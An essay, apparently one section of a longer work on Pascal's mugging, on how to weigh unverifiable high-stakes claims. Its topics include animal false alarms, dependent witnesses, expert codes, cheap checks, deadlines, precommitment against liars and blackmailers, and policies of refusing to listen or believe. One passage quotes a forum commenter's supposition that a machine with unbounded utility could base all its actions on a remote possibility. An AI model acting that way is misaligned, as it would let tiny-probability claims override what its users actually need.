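In some settings people are too tolerant of bad warnings. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee asked laboratory participants what they would pay for warnings of a known risk. Participants would pay less for worse warnings, but the reduction was too small. When the risk was low, they didn't allow enough for the cost of extra false alarms. In *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, Horne and Nevo (2025) ran three experiments with 1,313 people and found that they relied on warning labels on news headlines even when the labels were mistaken. Readers have no reason to trust the next label less if they never learn that the last one was wrong.

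### Monkeys and drongos

Some animals keep track of who raised a false alarm. In the 1980s the primatologists Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth played recorded calls to wild vervet monkeys in Kenya. Vervets have two different-sounding calls that they use when another group of vervets comes near. The researchers repeatedly played one monkey's recording of one of these calls when no other group was around, until the listeners paid little attention. The listeners then ignored that monkey's other call too, but they still responded when a different monkey gave it.

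Their distrust also depended on the type of alarm. When a monkey's leopard alarm had proved unreliable, the others still responded to her eagle alarm. This seems sensible if she is merely bad at recognising leopards, but if she were lying, it would let her deceive them again about each other kind of predator.

The fork-tailed drongo, a bird in the Kalahari Desert, exploits this kind of weakness. Drongos follow meerkats and birds called pied babblers, and give genuine alarms when they see a predator. They also give false alarms when one of these animals has found food, then take the food when the animal flees. In 2014 Tom Flower and colleagues reported in *Science* that the 64 drongos they studied used 51 kinds of false alarm, many copied from other species. A drongo whose false alarm had failed often switched to another kind on its next attempt, and was more likely to succeed if it did. When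 the researchers played recordings to babblers, the babblers responded less when the same alarm was repeated, but not when it changed.

Changing its call helps the drongo in much the same way as changing its name would, because a babbler that hears a starling's alarm can't easily blame the drongo. The babbler also has good reason to keep responding even if the drongo lies most of the time. If being caught by a hawk is 1,000 times as bad as losing a mouthful of food, the babbler should flee even when only one alarm in 500 is genuine.

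## How much do a second source and a check add?

The woman with $100 may have time to ask someone else about the stranger's story or to check it, whereas the babbler has no time to look for the hawk.

Her prior for the story was one in a million, and the stranger's word has a likelihood ratio of 20. Suppose a porter at the hospital tells her the same thing, also with a ratio of 20. If the two reports are independent, the ratios multiply to 400. Her credence rises to about 1 in 2,500, and paying is worth 0.4 lives, four times what the charity would save. But if the porter is only repeating what the stranger told him, he would say it whether or not it was true. His report then has a ratio of 1, so the total stays at 20 and paying is still worth only 0.02 lives.

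She may not know whether the porter is copying the stranger. Suppose each man would certainly report a real emergency, and has a 1 in 20 chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If their reports are independent, together they multiply the odds of a real emergency by 400. A one-in-ten chance that the porter is copying reduces that factor to about 138. If there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone she asks is copying the stranger, even a thousand people can't raise it above 200. If the chance is one in two, the limit is 40, and she shouldn't pay however many people agree with him.

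### A witness for Henry

In McGrew's model, Henry's first story, about meeting Woody Allen in a bookshop, raised the probability that he was a liar from 1 per cent to just over 50, and a second story about another celebrity raised it to 99. Suppose instead that a woman who has never met Henry says she saw him with Allen in the bookshop, and that the same figures apply to her. If the meeting didn't happen, both must be liars, which has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000. The meeting is now about 99 per cent likely, and the probability that Henry is a liar falls to about 2 per cent. McGrew describes this as agreement restoring the credibility that one witness had lost.

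A person therefore becomes less credible when he tells a second story, but more credible when a second witness confirms the first. McGrew compares Henry's case to winning lotteries. Winning three lotteries of 100 tickets each is as unlikely as winning one lottery of a million tickets, but it is more reasonable to suspect cheating after the three wins, because cheating on the winner's behalf would explain all of them at once. Lying would explain all of Henry's stories in the same way.

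The less likely Henry's meeting was to begin with, the more witnesses he needs. If its prior probability were one in a million, the meeting would still be only about 1 per cent likely after the woman's report, because both witnesses would more probably be lying. A third independent witness would raise the probability of the meeting to about 50 per cent.

Agreement is stronger evidence when the witnesses agree on something odd. Suppose two callers who have never met tell the mayor where the dam has cracked. Half of all pranksters say the crack is at the foot of the dam, and the rest pick one of 100 other places at random. If both callers name the same ladder in the east tunnel, a second prankster would have had only a 1 in 200 chance of matching the first, so the match has a likelihood ratio of about 200. If both name the foot of the dam, the ratio is 2. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of Bovens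 and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which a less plausible report from several independent witnesses may deserve more confidence than a more plausible one.

But if the callers use the same words, the mayor should suspect that one copied the other. She has less reason to suspect copying if their reports fit together without repeating each other, as when one mentions the crack and the other complains that the pumps in the east tunnel have been running all night.

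In *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020) tested whether people reason like this. They asked 100 participants how reliable economists were and how likely the UK stock market was to crash within six months. Participants then read that an economist was completely certain of a crash, and later that a second and a third were too. They trusted the first economist less after the prediction, then more once the others agreed. When they learned that all three had studied at the same bad school, they lowered their trust and thought a crash less likely.

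In a second experiment with another 100 people, some learned only that the economists had gone to the same school, which might have been good or bad, while others learned that they had gone to different schools. Those told about the shared school also made a correction. The experiments mainly tested the direction of these changes, so people may still correct too little. The economists also had no motive to lie.

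### One cause behind many reports

The mathematician Charles Babbage objected to Hume that enough independent witnesses could make any miracle credible, provided each tells the truth more often than not. His arithmetic is right. Five witnesses with a likelihood ratio of 20 each would overcome odds of a million to one. (A stranger who claimed to control a googolplex lives would need about 8 × 10^99 of them to overcome the leverage penalty.)

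Ahmed (2015), in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses*, replies that even witnesses who have had no contact may lack the independence that Babbage needs. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (2018) explains his example, in which honest and sceptical observers sit in a ring of sealed cells facing a stage. They have never communicated, and each writes that a man walked across a tank of water. A good enough illusion would have fooled them all. If it was an illusion, each mistaken report is evidence that it was convincing, which makes the next mistaken report more likely.

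The mayor could face the same problem. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the dam will leak tonight, and a 1 in 100 chance that rain will leave a harmless streak that looks exactly like a leak from the street. If a hundred people then report a dark streak, she can be confident that it is there, but a leak is still only a hundredth as likely to be the cause as rain, so her credence in a leak is about 1 per cent. Another hundred reports from the street wouldn't change that, but a different kind of evidence could. Philosophical Disquisitions makes this point about witnesses who had helped to set up the stage or stood beneath the tank. If an inspector finds water in the tunnel behind the wall, which is 50 times more likely with a leak than with rain, the mayor's credence rises to about one in three.

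### Witnesses the sender supplies

A liar can arrange a second source by asking a friend to confirm his story, opening a second account, or giving the woman a "hospital" telephone number that he answers himself. If one liar in four could produce an accomplice, the second report has a likelihood ratio of at most 4. Multiplied by the stranger's ratio of 20, that gives at most 80, and she needs more than 100.

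Mentioning witnesses is easier than producing them. Paul told the Corinthians that 500 people saw Jesus after his resurrection, but Philosophical Disquisitions points out that this is one report, not 500.

He can also use honest people. If he sends a false story to three newspapers and none of them checks it, the woman will read three sincere accounts by journalists who have never spoken to one another. She should ask where each source got its information. She should also choose her own witnesses, because the stranger can prepare the two people he names but not everyone she might reach through the hospital's switchboard.

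### Two engineers and a code

Two experts can be more useful than one even if both want to exaggerate. *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) starts from an earlier finding that a receiver can learn the exact truth from several perfectly informed experts if the range of possible answers is large enough. In some versions, she responds to conflicting reports in a way that all the experts dislike, so no expert gains by lying alone. But if experts sometimes make mistakes, their reports will conflict even when everyone is honest, and the receiver will prefer to act on her best guess instead.

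Ambrus and Lu avoid this problem by having each expert supply half of the answer. The table applies their idea to the valley, where from 0 to 1,000 people may be in danger and each of two engineers wants 50 more people moved than are in danger. The engineers send their messages at the same time, and the mayor looks up the combination.

| First engineer says | Second says 1 | Second says 2 | Second says 3 | Second says 4 | Second says 5 |
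|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–40 | 200–240 | 400–440 | 600–640 | 800–840 |
| 2 | 840–880 | 40–80 | 240–280 | 440–480 | 640–680 |
| 3 | 680–720 | 880–920 | 80–120 | 280–320 | 480–520 |
| 4 | 520–560 | 720–760 | 920–960 | 120–160 | 320–360 |
| 5 | 360–400 | 560–600 | 760–800 | 960–1,000 | 160–200 |

If 270 people are in danger, the first engineer should say 2 and the second 3, and the mayor moves 260. The first engineer would like her to move 320, but if he says 1 instead, she moves 420, which is further from what he wants. His other messages are even worse for him. Any two ranges in the same row or column are at least 120 people apart, so neither engineer can get her to move just 50 more people. Her typical error is about 12 people, compared with 126 when she had one engineer with the same bias.

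The range of possible answers must be large compared with the experts' biases. In a valley of 1,000 people, no version of this code works if each engineer wants more than about 62 extra people moved. In a larger valley, the mayor could use narrower ranges and still keep the ranges in each row and column far apart.

Ambrus and Lu prove that such a code still works when an engineer usually measures the exact number but occasionally gets an unrelated one. Small errors in every measurement are harder to handle. If 280 people are in danger and the engineers measure 279 and 281, they will say 2 and 4, and the mayor will move 460. An engineer whose measurement falls near a boundary may then prefer to send a different message, which gives the other a reason to change his, and the code can break down. Ambrus and Lu restore it under certain conditions by adding an impartial mediator or a second round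 of messages. They don't know in general how much the experts could convey in a single round.

The code deters only an engineer who lies alone. If 260 people are in danger, the two engineers can agree to send the messages for 280–320, and the mayor will move 300, which suits both engineers better. When the engineers collude, they act as a single sender, and the mayor gets only the vague messages that one engineer would send.

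The experts must also care about getting the response roughly right. The stranger and his accomplice want $100 whatever the truth is, so the code would not help the woman even if the two had never met. Ambrus and Lu see the code mainly as a procedure a policymaker could propose, since experts would be unlikely to arrive at such an arbitrary division of labour by themselves.

### Checking first

Suppose a man receives a message that thieves are about to take $50,000 from his bank account, and that a $100 security service will stop them. He thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this is true and that the service would work. Paying saves him $50 on average and costs $100, so he loses $50 on average. But if he can first find out for certain with a $1 phone call to his bank, he will pay the $100 only if the threat is real and the service would work. He then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining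 $49,900, worth $49.90 on average, or $48.90 after the cost of the call.

The check is worth $1 even if it misses almost half of the false messages, as long as it always confirms true ones. He has to find the bank's number himself, because the one in the message may belong to the thieves.

A mugger can exploit a willingness to check as well as a willingness to pay. If the man's credence is one in a billion, a $1 check on a $50,000 loss is a waste of money. If the threatened loss rises to $50 billion and his credence stays the same, the check seems to be worth about $50. A belief cap also limits what he should spend on checking, because a check can't be worth more than the expected loss.

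### A deadline

The message may also set a ten-minute deadline. Checking with the bank is the only option with a positive expected value, so if he can't reach the bank in that time, he should ignore the message.

A liar has a good reason to invent a deadline, because a check would expose him. But real dangers can be urgent too. A thief can empty an account in ten minutes, and a dam can fail before an inspector arrives. Suppose half of true messages and 90 per cent of false ones give a deadline too short for a check. Such a deadline has a likelihood ratio of about 0.56, which lowers the recipient's credence from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,800. A message that leaves enough time for a check has a ratio of 5 and raises it to about 1 in 200. A deadline is hardly any evidence of dishonesty when the danger is of a kind that almost always arrives suddenly.

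He may be able to get more time to check. If he can freeze the account overnight for $10 and ring the bank in the morning, he comes out about $17 ahead on average, even with a credence of 1 in 1,800. The mayor could begin lowering the water while an inspector looks at the wall. An honest engineer would welcome this, but someone who wanted the houses empty might insist on a full evacuation. The mayor can also arrange checks before she needs them, such as a gauge she can read from her office. She may be able to check the deadline from how fast the water is rising.

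### Who should choose what to check?

The receiver can often check only part of a claim. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, studied this with 192 students who played 30 rounds of a card game. The sender had two cards, each worth from 1 to 9, and made a claim about their values to the receiver. He earned a point if she accepted his hand. She earned a point for accepting a good hand (a total of at least 11) or rejecting a bad one. Before deciding, she could see only one of the cards. In half the sessions she chose which one, and in the other half the sender did.

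According to earlier theory by Glazer and Rubinstein, the best result the receiver can achieve is the same whether she or the sender chooses which card to reveal. If the sender shows his higher card, she can accept whenever it is 7 or more, which is the right decision for 66 of the 81 possible hands. If she chooses, his claims can still direct her to the higher card.

Burdea and colleagues found that senders told the truth about fewer than one bad hand in five. When senders claimed to have a good hand and could choose which card to show, they showed the higher one 96 per cent of the time. Receivers who could choose checked the card with the higher claimed value only 65 per cent of the time. Choosing helped receivers catch lies, as the sender had misreported the checked card in 30 per cent of cases, compared with less than 4 per cent when the sender chose. But receivers who chose also often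 saw a low card that told them little about the other one. Receivers' earnings did not differ significantly between the two arrangements.

In both versions receivers earned less than they could have. When the sender chose the card, receivers who saw a 6 accepted the hand more than 40 per cent of the time, although they would clearly have done better to reject it. A receiver can apparently let the sender choose what she checks if she sets a high enough standard. But these receivers knew the odds of every hand, and the sender had only two cards to choose from. With 50 cards to choose from, he would almost always have had a 9 to show.

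## Should claims about stakes count as evidence at all?

The receivers in the card game could use the rules to work out how much evidence a claim provided. The woman with $100 has no such rules, and she could save herself trouble by ignoring anyone who merely says that lives are at stake.

She could do this in several ways. She might hear the stranger out and leave her credence at 1 in a million. She might let it rise to 1 in 50,000, as Bayes' rule requires, but keep her money because of a policy she adopted last year. Or she might hang up before he states the number. The first is a refusal to believe, the second a refusal to act, and the third a refusal to listen, so each needs a separate defence.

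### What free evidence is worth

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that anyone calculating a probability should use all the evidence she has. By this principle of total evidence, the woman has to take into account that the stranger said what he did.

A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why anyone should follow the principle. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains Ayer's example of a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given that fact and many others. On the theory Ayer was criticising, both figures are correct, because each states how strongly the evidence it is based on supports the conclusion that Eclipse will win. The theory doesn't explain why a gambler should prefer the figure based on more evidence.

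I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a short proof, which Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had partly anticipated decades earlier. Suppose someone can act now or first look at some free evidence. Let P(H) be the probability of each hypothesis, P(E | H) the probability of each possible result if that hypothesis is true, and u the utility of an act under that hypothesis. The two choices are then worth

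acting now: max over acts of Σ_E Σ_H P(H) P(E | H) u

looking first: Σ_E max over acts of Σ_H P(H) P(E | H) u

Someone who looks at the evidence before acting can choose the best act for each possible result, and she can still choose the act she would have taken without looking. Looking first therefore can't have a lower expected utility than acting now, and it has a higher one if some result would change her choice. Good applied the same reasoning to evidence a person already has, by treating it as a record that she can consult without giving anything up.

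Suppose the mayor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the dam will fail tonight and kill 1,000 people, and that an evacuation does as much harm as 20 deaths. If she ignores the engineer, she should leave everyone at home, and the expected harm is 10 deaths. If he gives a warning 90 per cent of the time when the dam is failing and 9 per cent of the time when it isn't, she should evacuate whenever he warns her. This cuts the expected harm to the equivalent of about 3 deaths.

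If he warned her 9 per cent of the time in either case, listening would gain her nothing, because she would do the same thing whatever he said. A ratio of 1.5 would not help either, because a warning would raise her credence only to about 1.5 per cent, and she needs 2 per cent to justify an evacuation. A ratio far enough below one could be useful, because his silence could then raise her credence to 2 per cent.

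So the theorem supports listening only when it takes no time or money, or when it might change what the receiver does. Reading 10,000 appeals at ten seconds each takes about 28 hours. If no bare appeal could persuade the woman to pay, she can delete them all without contradicting the theorem.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out what else the proof assumes. The agent has to be certain that she will update her beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner who has no reason to want an experiment, because he expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. Looking also must not change what the agent is looking at. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, but he uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry.

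Both assumptions can fail when someone else supplies the evidence. A skilled liar may lead the woman to update her beliefs incorrectly, and he may have phoned her because she was willing to listen.

### When a claim is no evidence

The woman can disregard a claim without violating the principle of total evidence if she would be just as likely to hear it whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio is then exactly one, so conditioning on the claim doesn't change her credence.

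Suppose a computer program sends her the same appeal on 99 days in 100, whatever is happening in the world. On a day with a real emergency, there is also a 50 per cent chance that an honest person sends her an appeal in the same words. She then has a 99.5 per cent chance of getting at least one copy on a day with an emergency and a 99 per cent chance on any other day, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.005. It would be exactly 1 only if the program never missed a day or honest people never used those words. (Two copies on one day would be excellent evidence, since the program sends only one.)

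For claims of ordinary size, the difference between 1 and 1.005 doesn't matter. If her credence is one in a million that 1,000 lives depend on her $100, paying is worth 0.001 expected lives before she reads the appeal. Reading it adds 0.000005, and paying would have to be worth 0.1 for her to prefer it to giving to the charity. Under a leverage penalty, these figures stay the same however many lives the appeal mentions.

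If her credence has a floor, refusing to count the claim as evidence would not protect her. Suppose she thinks there is at least a 10^-30 chance that paying would secure any number of lives the sender cares to name. If he names 10^40, paying was already worth 10 billion expected lives before she read the appeal. A ratio of 1.005 adds 50 million, an increase of only half a per cent.

A commenter under *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar point in reply to another commenter's argument that, with 3^^^3 units of utility at stake, even a change of one in a googolplex in the probability would decide the matter. The reply is that this happens only if the reasons for and against paying were already balanced to within one in a googolplex. Otherwise the imbalance had decided the matter before the mugger spoke. The other commenter then agrees that a very similar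 problem arises without any mugger. The existence of monotheistic religion is weak evidence for a god who punishes theft from the cookie jar with eternal torture, and a machine with unbounded utility might base everything it does on some such possibility.

### A policy that attracts liars

The woman might accept all this and still decide in advance not to pay. Suppose that one genuine request reaches her each year, that meeting it does $10,000 worth of good, and that each payment costs her $100. If N false claimants also ask and she pays everyone, her net gain is

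10,000 − 100 × (N + 1)

This is positive only if N is below 99. If exactly 99 liars ask, one request in 100 is genuine, and the expected benefit of each payment equals its cost.

But the number of liars depends on how often she pays. Suppose 1,000 people are willing to deceive her, and their costs of asking are spread evenly between $0 and $250. Each one asks if his expected payment is more than his cost. If she pays $100 for every request, 400 of them ask, but if she pays only a random half of requests, 200 do.

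| Share of requests she pays | False claimants | Her net gain in a year |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | $0 |
| 1 in 8 | 50 | about $610 |
| 1 in 4 | 100 | −$25 |
| 1 in 2 | 200 | −$5,050 |
| all | 400 | −$30,100 |

Her best policy is to pay about one request in eight. Refusing every request is worse than that, but it is much better than paying everyone, and safer if she doesn't know how many people would lie to her.

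She also has to stick to the policy. Suppose she decides about each request when it arrives. If the liars expected her to refuse, none would ask, so the next request would be genuine and she should pay it. If they expected her to pay, 400 would ask, and she should refuse. The only stable outcome is that 99 liars ask, she pays about a quarter of the requests, and on average she gains nothing. She could gain $610 a year by committing in advance to pay only one in eight, even though each request she turned down would then be worth more than $100 to grant.

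The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz distinguishes binding oneself from deciding. Someone who has bound herself carries out her plan without choosing again based on what she knows by then. A resolution she can reconsider when a convincing stranger calls doesn't bind her in this sense.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes one way to do it, which is to make a commitment by visibly and irreversibly reducing some of one's own payoffs. In one of his examples, a player attaches a penalty of 5 to one of his two options. His opponent then knows that he will choose the other and adapts, which raises the player's payoff from 2 to 5. The player never incurs the penalty. Similarly, the woman could put her money in an account from which she can't pay strangers, provided the strangers know about it.

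Her policy has this effect only if liars respond to it. Someone who sends the same message to ten million people won't send fewer because she has stopped paying, so her refusal doesn't change N. But N does depend on how many of the ten million pay. If they all refused, the sender would have no reason to write, but each payment gives him more reason to bother the rest.

The argument is also weaker when the stakes have no limit, because no amount of money lost by attracting liars could outweigh an unlimited benefit. A commenter under *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* calculates that someone with all the money in the world who paid $10 for each one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a reward would have a 94 per cent chance of going broke before winning. But the 6 per cent chance of winning could still justify all those payments if the reward were large enough.

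### When knowing more hurts

The woman loses money to liars because they know she will listen and respond. Similarly, in many games, a player does worse when the other players know that she will have more information.

Suppose two people each claim part of $100, and both get nothing if their claims total more than $100. If the second person will see the first's claim before making his own, the first can claim $99, and the second can do no better than claim the remaining dollar. The first can't exploit his position this way if he knows that nobody will see his claim. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) mentions this kind of harm to the second player, and proves that almost every game can have a negative marginal value of information unless something limits how the game may change. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues,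 1997) gives examples in which information benefits both players, harms both, or benefits only the one who doesn't get it.

*Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a LessWrong review of Schelling's book, describes two parachutists who land apart in the mountains and have to meet. One deliberately breaks his radio so that it can send messages but not receive them. He then announces where he is and sits down, and his companion has to climb for two days to reach him.

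*Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) analyses a game in which one player can buy a chance of learning the other's move. If the price is low, the second player protects herself with a safe choice that leaves both worse off. The first player would therefore rather not have the information, or would like to commit to ignoring it. Similarly, if the authorities can trace calls to a telephone line for anonymous warnings, people who fear exposure won't ring.

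Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that these examples compare equilibria of two different games. If we treat both games as parts of one larger game, a player who alone becomes better informed can't be worse off. In the $100 example, the second player would lose nothing by secretly looking at the other's claim. He loses $49 of the $50 he would get from an even split because the first player expects him to look.

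A receiver who can commit in advance to how she will respond to each message seems to have little need to stop listening. Research on games where an informed sender talks to a receiver supports this. According to *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020), a receiver with three or more possible actions can be worse off for having learned something before the sender speaks, because it changes what he is willing to tell her. But *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) proves that if she can make such a commitment, extra information never hurts her in any game of this kind.

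People who can't bind themselves may have to avoid the message instead. Schelling describes a motorist who avoids looking at the policeman directing traffic. If he ignored a signal he had evidently seen, the policeman would have to fine him, whereas a driver who hasn't seen it just looks stupid. Children avoid a parent's warning glance for the same reason. These tactics depend on the other person realising that the message wasn't received. A blackmailer who thinks his victim has read the letter may carry out his threat even if she threw it away unopened.

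### Threats, offers and warnings

A known policy of refusing works best against threats, because it may prevent the harm as well as the payment. Refusing a genuine offer gives up the benefit, and refusing to act on a genuine warning, like the engineer's, leaves the danger in place.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example of a threat. Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and Alice can destroy all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself. She says she will do it unless he sends her $1,000. Suppose he pays such demands with probability q, and that she always carries out her threat if he refuses. Her expected gain from threatening him is

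1,000q − 500(1 − q)

which is positive only if q is above one third. If Bob is known to refuse slightly more than two such demands in three, she does better to leave him alone. But if she can bluff, and walk away at no cost when he refuses, any chance that he will pay makes it worth her while to try.

After a refusal, Alice would gain nothing by spending the $500, unless she wanted to frighten someone else. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, calls this a threat's built-in implausibility. Carrying out a threat is usually harmful to the threatener or irrational, so the threatener has to find a way to be believed. Promises have a similar weakness, because a mugger who already has Pascal's wallet gains nothing by granting him happy days. But if Pascal stops believing promises, he loses whatever the honest ones would have brought him, whereas if Bob stops giving in to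 threats, he loses only when someone carries one out.

Suppose Bob would face ten such demands a year if he were known to pay, at a total cost of $10,000. If he were known to refuse, he would face only people who enjoy doing damage, and one of them would destroy his $10,000 in one year out of 20. Refusing would then cost him an average of $500 a year. Paying would be as good only if such a person destroyed his $10,000 every year.

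Schelling gives two ways to protect people who might otherwise give in to threats. A sufficiently severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail protects the victim, since the blackmailer knows that she won't pay. A secret ballot protects voters because they can't prove how they voted, so threatening them is pointless. Secrecy doesn't help when the demand is for cash, because the blackmailer can count it.

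Threats aren't always easy to recognise. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions the blurred distinctions between extortion, trade and legitimate threats, such as a threat of criminal prosecution. Suppose a man wants $100 a month to keep a pump running that protects the valley from floods. He is selling a service if he bought the pump himself, but extorting money if he took it over from the town. The mayor faces the same choice between paying and flooding either way, so to tell which it is, she needs to know what he would have done if he had never expected her to pay.

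Anyone who adopts a rule against giving in to threats also has to decide on exceptions. One commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* would refuse ordinary muggers because refusing should reduce the number of later muggings. He would probably give in to a threat that couldn't recur, such as one from a mugger who appeared out of thin air, and he would help pay to deflect a meteor. The meteor is a sensible exception because paying to deflect one doesn't make others more likely. But he would normally hear about the meteor from a person, and any liar can describe a unique emergency. The exception is therefore safe only if it depends on something he can check about the emergency.

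### Leaving reasons out

A person may also decide not to act on certain considerations because she expects to weigh them badly. The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), calls a reason for not acting on some other reason an exclusionary reason. In his example, a friend tells Ann about an investment late one evening, and she has to decide before midnight. She is tired and upset and doesn't trust her judgement, so she turns it down without concluding that it is a bad investment. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her view of the investment's merits that night, but it doesn't count against the investment itself.

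Ann can keep thinking about the investment, and can even believe that it is probably a good one, but she rules out acting on that belief. The woman with $100 could treat a stranger's story the same way, and so respect the principle of total evidence and still keep her money.

Whether she should judge each case depends on how easily people fool her. Suppose she receives 200 requests a year, one of them genuine, with the same costs and benefits as before. If she judges each story by how convincing it sounds, she pays the genuine claimant 60 per cent of the time, which is worth $5,940 on average. If she also pays 40 per cent of the false claimants, they cost her $7,960, so she would do better to refuse everyone. If she pays only 20 per cent of them, they cost her $3,980, and she should judge each case. She breaks even at about 30 per cent.

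If she knew these rates and applied them calmly to every call, she wouldn't need a rule, because she could use Bayes' theorem to work out when a convincing story was still too likely to be false. The rule is for someone who knows this beforehand but forgets it during the call. Like Skyrms's prisoner, she doesn't expect to respond correctly to what she learns, so Good's theorem gives her no reason to base her decision on the evidence.

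The writer Scott Alexander describes a similar policy for arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's revised history of the ancient world and finding it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive but contradicted one another. They variously explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor's tidal waves. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what the professors said. If someone gives him a brilliant argument that the professors are wrong, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

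This is a refusal to believe, which goes further than Ann's refusal to act. Alexander defends it with the likelihood ratio. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, sounding convincing is no evidence that an argument is true. That is correct, but the example of the cranks doesn't quite show that the ratio is one. If four theories exclude one another, at most one is true, so at least three of the four convincing arguments had false conclusions. A one-in-four chance would still be much higher than most people would have given any of these theories beforehand. He also needs the observation that he can't tell a good argument from a bad one in this field.

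Alexander restricts the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He also admits that the policy has a drawback. People who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

### Emergencies that nobody answers

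All these policies of refusal also reject some true claims, which is a serious drawback. If the engineer has found a real crack but has no evidence except his word, a mayor who disregards unsupported claims will let the valley flood. In the example with 1,000 potential liars, even the best policy turns away seven out of eight genuine requests.

One reply is that honest people, like liars, adapt to a policy. An engineer who knows that the mayor ignores telephone calls but responds to photographs will carry a camera. If the mayor announces which evidence she accepts, and chooses evidence that is easy for honest people to provide and hard to fake, she will miss fewer emergencies than someone who ignores callers without explanation. This helps people who know her policy before the emergency and can get the evidence in time, but not a passer-by who sees water coming through the wall and has never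 heard of her rules.

She can also limit what her refusal covers. She can have a rule against sending money to strangers and still spend a dollar checking a claim, or a rule against evacuating on one person's word and still send an inspector. Both responses give a liar little of what he wants, so they attract fewer false claims than sending the money or evacuating would. They still attract some, particularly from pranksters who enjoy getting an inspector sent out.

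The reply that refusals cost little overall depends on how much genuine requests are worth. If they are worth $10,000 each on average, the woman should stop paying once there are 99 liars for every honest claimant. If they are worth $1 million, she should continue until there are 9,999. She has to estimate that average from cases somebody has checked, because liars could raise the limit themselves if she used the figures in the requests.

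She may also be able to hand the decision to someone less easily fooled. Alexander thinks doctors are right to ignore exciting new studies until the institutions that vet medical research have checked them, and a donor can likewise leave strangers' appeals to a charity that investigates them. This works when the need can wait and others can meet it. But if the stranger is telling the truth and only she can help him tonight, no charity will reach him in time, and under any of these policies she will most likely do nothing.
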